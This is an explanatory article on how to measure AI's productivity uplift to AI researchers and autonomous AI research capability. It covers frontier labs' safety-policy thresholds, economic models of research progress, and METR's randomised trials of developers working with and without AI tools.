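# Measuring How Much AI Speeds Up AI Researchers, and Whether AI Can Do the Research Alone

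## Two claims about AI in AI research, and the evidence each calls for

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI models more capable, including thinking up ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training and evaluating models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build some of the most capable models and now use them in this work. In their published safety policies, all three treat certain changes in AI R&D as danger signs. One is uplift, which means that AI makes human researchers much more productive. Another is autonomous research capability, which means that AI becomes able to do the research without humans.

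The worry behind both claims is speed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that automated AI R&D could accelerate AI so much that every other threat the company tracks, including weapons development, would arrive very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds the concern that new capabilities could outpace the company's oversight, including its methods for keeping the AI under human control.

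### A week in a research team

Suppose five researchers want a model that makes fewer mistakes in long calculations. On Monday they debate whether to train on different data, change what the training rewards, or first find out what kind of mistakes the model makes. On Tuesday and Wednesday they write code for the two ideas they chose and put together the data. The experiments then run overnight or for days. They require compute, meaning time on specialised chips, and the team has a limited share of it, so some ideas have to wait. On Friday the researchers read the results, discover that a bug has spoiled one experiment, and start deciding what to try the following week.

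In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work into much the same stages. AI has got furthest in coding, where it generates half of the new code at Google, according to figures they cite from its parent company. For choosing ideas, they cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is still much easier than deciding what a team should work on for a month. AI could also help monitor large training runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and step in during the run, but there is little data on how well this works. AI systems already chart results and look for patterns across experiments.

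AI can assist with any of these stages or take it over. It assists when a researcher asks a chatbot why a program crashes and then fixes the program herself. Taking over usually involves an agent, an AI model connected to tools such as a code editor and a command line. An agent works towards a goal in many steps. It runs a program, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again, without needing a person to approve each step. An agent that writes all of a team's code has taken over one stage but not the whole project, because the researchers still chose the question and have to decide whether to believe the answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI does more, people may spend more of their time checking that the experiments were the right ones and ran correctly.

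### Two worlds, or one task

Uplift is how much more people achieve with AI than the same people would have achieved without it. If the five researchers finish by Friday with AI's help, nobody can observe what they would have done in the same week without it. That unobserved week is the counterfactual, and every estimate of uplift needs some substitute for it.

Uplift also depends on how a model is used. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into people's workflows than from any model by itself. The same model might transform one team's work and do little for another's.

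A randomised trial is the most trustworthy way to estimate how the same work would have gone without AI. Researchers collect a set of tasks and randomly decide, for each one, whether the person doing it may use AI. If people chose for themselves, they would use AI where they expected it to help, so the tasks done with AI would differ from the others from the start. Bias caused by such differences between groups of people or tasks is called a selection effect. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial with software developers in 2025.

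Chance also affects a trial's result. Suppose a trial includes 100 tasks, which take an average of four hours without AI and three hours with it. The task speed-up is the time without AI divided by the time with it, here 4/3, or about 1.33. But random assignment may have put a few more easy tasks on the AI side. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, a range of values for the true speed-up that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 such trials. If the interval here ran from 0.9 to 2.0, AI might slow people down a little (anything below 1 is a slowdown) or double their speed. The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving its width would take about 400 tasks and give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.6. A trial that large would take a lot of skilled people's time,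 and the tool may be out of date by the time it ends.

Autonomous research capability is the ability of an AI system to complete research work without human help during the work. Measuring it doesn't require estimating how the same work would have gone without AI. An evaluator gives an agent a task, some tools and a time limit, lets it work without help, and grades the result. If the agent succeeds, that shows it can do the task. Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that they can compare newer and older models on the same problems. Many also record a human baseline, which is the time, cost or score of skilled people on the same tasks.

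For a single task, autonomy is therefore much easier to measure than speedup. Generalizing from benchmark tasks to research as a whole is harder. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and include little on coming up with research ideas or choosing among them. They also find it unclear how far higher scores translate into productivity once people have to fit the AI into real work.

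### Each without the other

AI assistants could make every researcher in a laboratory three times as productive without being able to finish a project alone. Suppose a typical project used to take a researcher thirty days, and the assistant now does twenty days' worth of it (the coding, the charts and a first pass at the analysis) almost instantly. The researcher still spends ten days choosing an approach, noticing that a number looks wrong and working out why, but can now finish three projects in the time that one used to take.

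An assistant working alone fails at every project, because every project includes some of those ten days, so the research would stop without the staff. A benchmark of complete projects would give a score of zero both before and after the assistants arrived, and anyone who followed only that benchmark would miss that the laboratory's output had tripled.

Suppose an agent can finish projects alone, but a project that takes $20,000 of salaries takes the agent $200,000 of compute. Its benchmark score is perfect, but its uplift is close to zero because a laboratory watching its budget will keep using its researchers instead. A company with plenty of money and too few researchers might still pay for the agent. If the cost then falls to $2,000, the agent's abilities and score stay the same, but the laboratory can now afford to run it on far more projects than its staff could take on. The benchmark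 score was therefore a correct early sign of the uplift, but it could not be used to predict when the uplift would come, because that depended on the price.

### What the safety policies require

Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026, and Google's dates from April 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the policy in August 2026, but OpenAI still applied it on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, an assessment of a new model. Together, the three policies contain seven conditions that relate to AI R&D.

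| Policy and level | Condition, in short | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | Models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Autonomy, and price |
| Anthropic, second route | AI capabilities advance at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Pace of progress, and its cause |
| OpenAI, High | The model's effect equals giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Uplift |
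| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | A research-scientist agent of superhuman ability | Autonomy |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | The model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Pace of progress, and its cause |
| Google, acceleration level | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace of progress, and its cause |
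| Google, automation level | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly equal cost | Autonomy, and price |

A good deal hangs on these lines. At its Critical level OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Only OpenAI's High level is about uplift itself. To show that a model has reached it, the company would have to compare its researchers' work using the model with their work using 2024 tools. It could run a trial, ask the researchers, or study records of their work.

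Evaluators can test the autonomy conditions by giving an agent work and observing it. But no benchmark contains the work of a company's entire research staff, so a developer has to extrapolate from the tasks it tested to the jobs it did not. Anthropic's and Google's conditions also depend on price, and the $200,000 agent fails both. At $80,000 it would come within Anthropic's factor of five but probably still miss Google's requirement of roughly equal cost. OpenAI sets no price for its superhuman agent. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI doesn't define the agent either, and that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, for biological and cyber risks while nobody outside the company tested it for self-improvement. Both complaints seem fair, the first because an evaluator cannot test whether an agent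 is "superhuman" without knowing which humans to compare it with, and at which tasks.

The remaining three conditions concern how fast a developer's models gain capability, from all causes combined. To assess this, a developer has to track the capability of successive models, show that the trend has steepened, and then determine how much of the change is due to AI and how much to hiring or more chips. Neither a trial nor a benchmark of autonomous research can establish all of this. Google allows the use of information about its own progress alongside formal evaluations. It explains that outsiders might work harder than its own testers to elicit most other dangerous capabilities, so tests for those have to be cautious. But it does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than Google does, so its own experience is a reasonable guide.

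The three conditions differ in how much acceleration they require and in how firmly a developer must establish the cause. OpenAI requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, for example a step like the one between its models o1 and o3 taking only four weeks. Google gives no number. Anthropic requires progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The doubling can be either observed or forecast. Anthropic is the least strict of the three about the cause, since it has to find only that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. In early November 2026, it stated in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed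 it.

Anthropic (2026) reworded its policy's language about doubling in April because readers had found an earlier version unclear. The policy now includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with three times as much compute as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of compute. Effective compute then grows ninefold. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so progress has doubled when a single year brings a gain of about 81 times. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to test their ideas on the same chips.

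## What "uplift" can mean, and how faster work becomes faster progress

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic wrote that its technical staff put their productivity uplift from the model at about four times, but estimated that this made the company's overall progress less than twice as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, couldn't tell from the card what the fourfold figure meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes several quantities that people call uplift, which can differ widely for the same week of work.

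### A researcher who builds dashboards

Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week. Before AI, she spends all of it planning experiments, running them and making sense of the results. She would like dashboards, web pages that chart her experiments as they run, but each would take twenty hours to build and isn't worth that much time. With AI, a dashboard takes one hour, so she builds ten a week and spends the other thirty hours on her original work, at the same speed as before.

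A dashboard is worth only a tenth of an hour of her usual work for every hour it would have taken to build by hand. Each dashboard is therefore worth two hours of her usual work, and all ten are worth twenty. Her week now produces the equivalent of fifty hours of usual work.

| Quantity | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | How much faster does she build a dashboard? | 20 times |
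| Current-work acceleration | How much longer would this week's work take without AI? | 5.75 times |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the work did the AI do? | 83%, by hours saved |
| Value uplift | How much more is her week's work worth? | 1.25 times |
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would all staff have to work, without AI, to match this? | 1.25 times, if all are like her |
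| Parallel labour acceleration | How much larger would the staff have to be, without AI, to match this? | More than 1.25 times |
| Pace of progress | How much faster do the company's models improve, from all causes? | Her week cannot settle it |

Current-work acceleration is high because it includes 200 hours of dashboard-building that she would never have done by hand. With her 30 hours of usual work, she completed 230 hours' worth of work in 40 hours.

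The AI saved 190 of those 230 hours, or 83%. Someone counting lines of code might instead credit it with nearly all of her code, while her diary would show that only a quarter of her time involved AI. Greenblatt thinks it is hard to turn any such share into an estimate of uplift. People also spend time learning enough about a task to tell the AI what to do, and it is unclear whether to count that as the person's work or the AI's.

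Serial labour acceleration compares the real world with one where nobody at the company has AI help but everyone does everything faster, including meetings and thinking. It is the speed, relative to normal, at which the company would be indifferent between the two. In the example it is 1.25, because she would then fit fifty hours' worth of usual work into her week. She would build no dashboards, because even at that speed they wouldn't be worth building by hand.

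Value uplift is almost the same measure, applied to one person. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) defines it as the gain in the value of people's work after they have changed which tasks they do. METR compares it with two speed-ups that are easier to measure, one on the tasks people did before AI and one on the tasks they do now. If people divide their time sensibly, value uplift lies between the two. The researcher's old tasks went no faster and her new ones went 5.75 times faster, so those two numbers alone would only narrow her value uplift to somewhere between 1 and 5.75.

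METR gives an example with a smaller gap. An engineer splits an eight-hour day between documents, which take an hour each, and pieces of code, which take five. AI cuts the time for a piece of code to one hour, and the engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 pieces of code a day to four of each. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.67. The new day's work would once have taken 24 hours, a speed-up of 3. If the day's value is the square root of documents times code, it has risen by a factor of 2.24.

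METR calls work "Cadillac tasks" if people do it only because AI has made it much faster, and if it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that such tasks can make the speed-up on new work exceed the gain in value by any factor. One of the two researchers began to build personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months, but he had never thought the apps worth much effort before, which is a good sign that they weren't worth much. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) therefore treats the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper bound on uplift.

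The dashboards could make her less productive. If they were worth a fiftieth as much as her usual work per hour of hand work, instead of a tenth, ten dashboards would be worth only four hours of her usual work. Her week would then yield 34 hours' worth instead of 40, although current-work acceleration would still be 5.75. A researcher who cared only about results would stop building them, because a task that AI makes twenty times faster is worth doing only if it has at least a twentieth of the usual value per hour of hand work. But Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that people may also write code with AI because they enjoy it.

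Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger, rather than faster, a staff would have to be to get the same benefit without AI. The new staff have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the old. For the same benefit, this number is higher than the serial one, because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, since they would need several rounds of trying changes and testing them. If doubling a staff helps only as much as making everyone about 1.4 times faster, matching a serial acceleration of 1.25 would take a staff about 1.56 times as large. OpenAI's High level, with its assistant for every researcher, is closer to a larger staff than to a faster one, although its assistants are all engineers rather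 than the same mix of people as the existing staff.

A reader who commented on Redwood Research's post objected that even the serial measure compares unlike things, because people working by hand at great speed would still write less code than people with AI and do more other work. This makes the question harder, but it still has an answer, because the company only has to say which of the two worlds would produce more valuable research.

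### Making half the job faster

Suppose a project takes 40 hours, with 20 for coding and 20 for everything else. If AI makes coding four times faster, the project takes 25 hours and the researcher works 1.6 times as fast overall. If AI makes coding twenty times faster, the project takes 21 hours and she works 1.9 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, she would still need the other 20 hours, so her output could at most double.

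This limit assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before. But when code takes almost no effort to produce, a researcher might build and test five versions of an idea instead of spending two days deciding which one to build, so the extra code replaces some of the thinking. Kwa illustrates the two extremes with left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, and butter and margarine, which can replace each other.

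Economists often use a middle case, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, the function multiplies her output by the square root of the increase in code. Twenty times as much code makes her about 4.5 times as productive, compared with 1.9 times under a fixed mix, and the gain has no upper limit. The effect of faster coding therefore depends heavily on how easily code can replace the rest of the work.

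Kwa, whose own estimate of uplift starts from code volume, rejects the assumption that projects need a fixed mix of coding and other work at Anthropic, because its staff's code output has grown far more than twofold. If coding had been half the work and every project had still needed the old mix, code output could have at most doubled, along with everything else. The argument holds only if the new code is as useful as the old, since many quickly made dashboards of little use would also raise the count.

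### From faster staff to faster progress

However fast its researchers become, a company's progress also depends on its experiment compute, the computing power it uses to test ideas. Greenblatt describes the combined effect with another Cobb-Douglas function:

research progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Here labour means serial labour acceleration, and each quantity is a multiple of its starting level. The exponents add to one, so doubling both inputs doubles research progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by 1.37. Faster researchers can get more from the same chips, for example by planning smaller experiments or catching a bug before it spoils a run, but each additional gain in speed helps less.

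With labour at 4 and compute unchanged, research progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times its old pace. Greenblatt then allows for the fact that research is only part of AI progress. He attributes about two thirds of that progress to better algorithms and the remaining third to larger training runs, which do not speed up just because the staff do:

overall progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

To double the speed of overall progress, research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, since two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. That would take a labour acceleration of about 5.3. Greenblatt's rough guess for Mythos was a labour acceleration of 1.55, which in this model makes overall progress about 1.18 times as fast.

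The exponent of 0.55 is his judgement and not a measurement. He considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, and they change the results a great deal:

| Labour exponent | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour needed for 2x overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34x | About 21x |
| 0.55 | About 1.75x | About 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.09x | About 3.7x |

If Anthropic's staff had become four times faster at everything, an exponent of 0.7 would mean that its progress had already doubled. With an exponent of 0.3, progress would not double until the staff became another five times faster. Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not show which exponent is right, because the disagreement is over how much research depends on chips.

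The labour acceleration needed to double AI progress also depends on how much of that progress comes from algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Kwa, using the same exponents, says that an acceleration of only 3.5 is enough, but that doubles research progress alone, leaving out larger training runs. In the worked example in Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress. If that were the real split, doubling overall progress would require research to go three times faster, and labour about 7.4 times faster.

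Greenblatt's figures hold experiment compute fixed to isolate the effect of AI assistance, but compute is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which alone would multiply research effort by about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labour acceleration reached 3.5, research effort would be about five times as large, but labour would account for only a doubling. Progress might rise less than effort, because improvements tend to get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Greenblatt's model deliberately leaves that out and compares the pace with and without AI at a single moment.

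### If thinking cannot replace chips

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. That seems doubtful at the extreme. If an idea works only in large models, somebody has to train a large model to find out, and a thousand years of thought may not replace the experiment. A function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, allows for this. With equal weight on the two inputs, it reads:

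research progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. As it falls below zero, labour becomes a worse substitute for compute, and research progress has a ceiling however much labour is added. The middle column below shows the ceilings given in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an article from the research group Forethought. The last column shows the labour needed to make research 2.5 times faster, which would double overall progress if Greenblatt's two-thirds share is right.

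| ρ | Maximum research progress with fixed compute | Labour needed for 2x overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | No maximum | 6.3x |
| −0.2 | 32x | 7.7x |
| −0.5 | 4x | 14x |
| −1 | 2x | Impossible |

The first row shows 6.3 instead of 5.3 because the weights are equal. For a modest acceleration, the choice of function makes little difference until ρ is well below zero. Without more chips, and with ρ at −1, even unlimited labour would raise overall progress to only 1.67 times its old pace.

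Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to the Forethought article, but they come from the wider economy and may not apply to AI research. Attempts to estimate ρ for AI have been inconclusive. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* cites work by Whitfill and Wu in which the estimate depends on how compute is measured. They found a positive ρ, which would remove the ceiling, when they counted all research compute, but got a very different result when they used the scale of the largest experiments.

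The ceiling also depends on the starting point. If a company started with one slow researcher using all its chips, the formula with ρ at −0.5 would limit any larger staff to four times that researcher's pace. Hundreds of researchers would plainly get far more than that from the same chips, so a value of ρ that fits small changes can be badly wrong for large ones. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a strongly limited CES, and trusts his formula for increases of up to about thirtyfold.

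### Five times, eight times or forty

In the Mythos system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what its staff reported. One reason it gave is that researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale. It did not publish the calculation.

Greenblatt was very sceptical that doubling progress would take a serial labour acceleration of forty. He thought forty would do much more than that, and that around five would be enough to double progress. He also cited a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, in which he understood the acceleration needed to be around eight. Greenblatt's own model is basically a simplified version of that one with somewhat different constants, so the gap between five and eight is no surprise, but the gap between eight and forty is harder to explain.

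One explanation is that Anthropic thinks labour matters much less. In Greenblatt's formula, a requirement of forty implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, a little below the lowest value he considers plausible. In the CES formula with equal weights, it implies a ρ of about −0.67, within the range economists have estimated elsewhere. So a requirement of forty isn't absurd, but Anthropic would need evidence that its research depends so heavily on chips, and outsiders have seen none.

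The other explanation is that forty measures something other than serial labour acceleration. Anthropic's caveat refers to uplift "on individual tasks", and the researcher with the dashboards had a speed-up of 5.75 on her current work when her real gain was 1.25. If the staff's answers were inflated in the same way, they might report forty by the time everyone was effectively working five times as fast. Greenblatt allows for this possibility and says that, if it is true, Anthropic should make that clear. Kwa also suspects that Anthropic's estimates and his own measure different quantities.

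I find the second explanation more likely to account for most of the gap, but it doesn't make the forty any more useful.

The company cannot tell when it is close to a threshold if nobody has defined the threshold's units. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its model, even informally, or to let a third party review it in private. A company that expects to need an uplift of forty to reach the threshold will worry much less about a reported uplift of four than one that expects to need five.

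In July 2026 Anthropic still judged that a later model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who thinks the company has crossed it, works backwards from a doubled pace of progress to the labour acceleration that would explain it.

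## Randomised trials of working with and without AI

Early randomised trials of AI coding tools had developers write small programs from scratch. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), developers built a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, finished 55.8% faster. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a 21% gain in speed on a set exercise inside a company. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) doubt that such results carry over to everyday work. Basic web servers are a small part of what programmers build, and AI models have probably seen many of them in training.

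Cui and colleagues (2025) instead studied everyday work, in three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study that reviews this research, adds that junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code well saw little or no measurable benefit. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), another paper by Cui and colleagues reported that weekly output rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

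These experiments counted pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared body of code. A developer who splits one change into two doubles the count without doing more work, and AI may well encourage this. Becker and colleagues, who ran their trial for METR, wanted to study real work using a measure that practices like this would not inflate.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code.

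Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. The developer estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer could choose any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR banned generative AI on the other tasks.

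The developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. They submitted the finished code to their project, where another developer typically reviewed it, and made any changes the reviewer wanted. Then they reported how many hours the task had taken, including the time spent on those changes. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and spent an average of two hours on each.

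Fixing the list before the coin toss meant that nobody could look more productive by cutting the work into smaller pieces. The advance estimates were useful for another reason. By chance, the tasks on the AI side were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. A plain comparison of average times therefore made AI look worse than it was, with tasks taking 34% longer. To allow for difficulty, the researchers fitted this equation:

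log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + ε

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise. The term with δ adjusts for how hard the developer expected the task to be, α is a constant, and ε covers everything else that makes a task quick or slow. β is the effect of AI, and e^β is the time with AI as a multiple of the time without it. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so its outcome could not influence the forecasts.

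The estimate of e^β was 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. That is a task speed-up of 0.84. The 95% interval was 2% to 39% longer.

### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts were even less accurate than the developers', with the economists predicting a time saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%.

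A time saving of 20% is a task speed-up of 1.25. The developers' own estimates overstated their speed with AI by about 50%.

The developers were decent at estimating task times in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they were wrong about whether AI was saving them time overall, and months of using it barely changed their minds.

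One reason for the gap may be that the developers had to guess how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study didn't fully explain it. The recordings and interviews offer some hints. With AI, people spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, checking the results, waiting, or doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said the work felt like less effort. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it, even if it wasn't speed.

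The gap is now a standard reason to distrust people's own estimates of uplift. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) cited the gap, along with other faults, as a reason to give the company's staff survey little weight.

The trial is stronger evidence against those beliefs than for a slowdown. The interval only just excludes no effect, and it was somewhat wider under a method that also accounted for chance in which developers took part. A time saving of 20% is about five standard errors from the result, which is far too many to explain by chance.

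### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first is overconfidence. The developers were free to ignore AI when it didn't help, so they should have been able to avoid a slowdown, but people who think a tool is saving them time will keep using it.

Another explanation is that the developers knew their projects so well. AI slowed them down most on the kinds of task they had done before. One developer who was new to a feature of Git, the system that tracks changes to code, thought AI had saved him three hours. Another developer doubted that AI could ever beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

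The projects were also large and complicated, and developers said AI sometimes made odd changes to unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove. Much of what the developers knew wasn't written down. For example, they might know that a strange-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it, but the AI couldn't tell.

Finally, the AI's output was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code himself. On tasks where they could use AI, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

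The researchers also found evidence against six explanations, most of which would have made the result an artefact of the trial:

| Possible explanation | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Developers broke the rules, or rarely used AI when they could | AI use in 3 of 54 recordings where METR had banned it, and no AI use in 16% of recordings where METR allowed it |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Developers with similar editors for both kinds of task took 24% longer with AI |
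| Developers abandoned inconvenient tasks | Those who left none of their assigned tasks undone took 21% longer with AI |
| Developers misreported their hours | Screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from the reported hours for the same tasks |
| The result depended on the choice of equation | Other equations gave similar results |
| The models were out of date | Developers mostly used the best models of the time |

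Ten explanations remained open. One was that developers might have done more work on a task when they had AI, for example by writing extra tests. With AI, they produced 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Also, the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

Inexperience with the tools is another possible explanation. At first, only one developer appeared to have more than fifty hours' practice in Cursor, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than a hundred hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him brought the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. With only one or two people in a group, a single person's result can make an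 apparent effect appear or vanish.

Results from later controlled experiments are still mostly positive. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists five in which work was faster and a couple that showed no significant difference or a lot of time spent on checking. They are difficult to combine into one estimate because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 productivity-related measures in research on coding assistants, while a typical study uses only five.

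METR's result applies to experts working on mature code with the tools of early 2025. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that he could believe AI had slowed him down then, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models. He thought that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. Becker and colleagues also warned that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

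### How many tasks a trial needs

One can estimate how large a trial has to be from the width of METR's 95% interval. On a natural log scale, the interval from 2% to 39% longer runs from 0.020 to 0.329. Such an interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was about 0.079.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real. This requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. A task speed-up of 1.1 is 0.095 on the logarithmic scale, so the standard error would have to be about 0.034. METR's trial had a standard error of 0.079 with 246 tasks. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, a trial would need (0.079 / 0.034)², or about 5.4, times as many tasks, roughly 1,300.

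| True task speed-up | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 1,300 |
| 1.25 | About 240 |
| 1.5 | About 75 |
| 2 | About 25 |

Paying developers $150 an hour for 1,300 tasks of two hours each would cost $390,000. The developers in METR's trial completed about 15 tasks each, so at that rate, 1,300 tasks would require about 85 developers.

These numbers hold only if the tasks are independent. If AI helps some developers much more than others, fifty more tasks from the same developer are less informative than fifty from new developers, and the trial has to be larger.

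Large effects take far fewer tasks to detect. If AI had doubled the speed of METR's developers, a few dozen tasks would probably have been enough to detect it. But measuring the size of a large effect precisely still takes many tasks. Distinguishing a speed-up of 2 from one of 2.2 again takes about 1,300.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Developers again chose their own tasks, and METR decided at random on which ones they could use AI, but it cut the pay to $50 an hour.

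| Group | Time with AI, compared with time without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. TFD (2026) analysed the data separately in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up for all participants combined. Averaging METR's two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, also gives 6%.

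When METR (2026) published these results in February, it called the data unreliable and said the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

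METR thinks people's higher expectations of AI were the main cause, and that the lower pay contributed. The participant who wrote about the first trial had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, even though the tools in that trial slowed most of the developers down. As the tools improve, people lose more by doing a task without them, so they have more reason to avoid the trial.

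### What happens when people hold tasks back

Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts 30 of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other 70. All the work would take 1,000 hours without AI and 30 + 700 = 730 hours with it, so the true saving is 27%.

The developers don't want to spend ten hours on tasks that AI could do in one, so they hold back those 30 tasks. The trial then includes only the 70 tasks that take ten hours either way, and it shows no saving. If they held back only 15 of the 30, the trial would include 85 tasks, AI would cut the total time from 850 hours to 715, and the saving would appear to be 16%.

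A larger trial wouldn't help, because using 7,000 tasks of the same kind instead of 70 would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

METR's survey of its participants doesn't show how large this bias was, because it covers what share of developers held tasks back, but not how many tasks they held back or how much time AI would have saved on them. METR believes the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the developers missing from the study may include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most to a company that wants to know how much its most enthusiastic researchers have gained.

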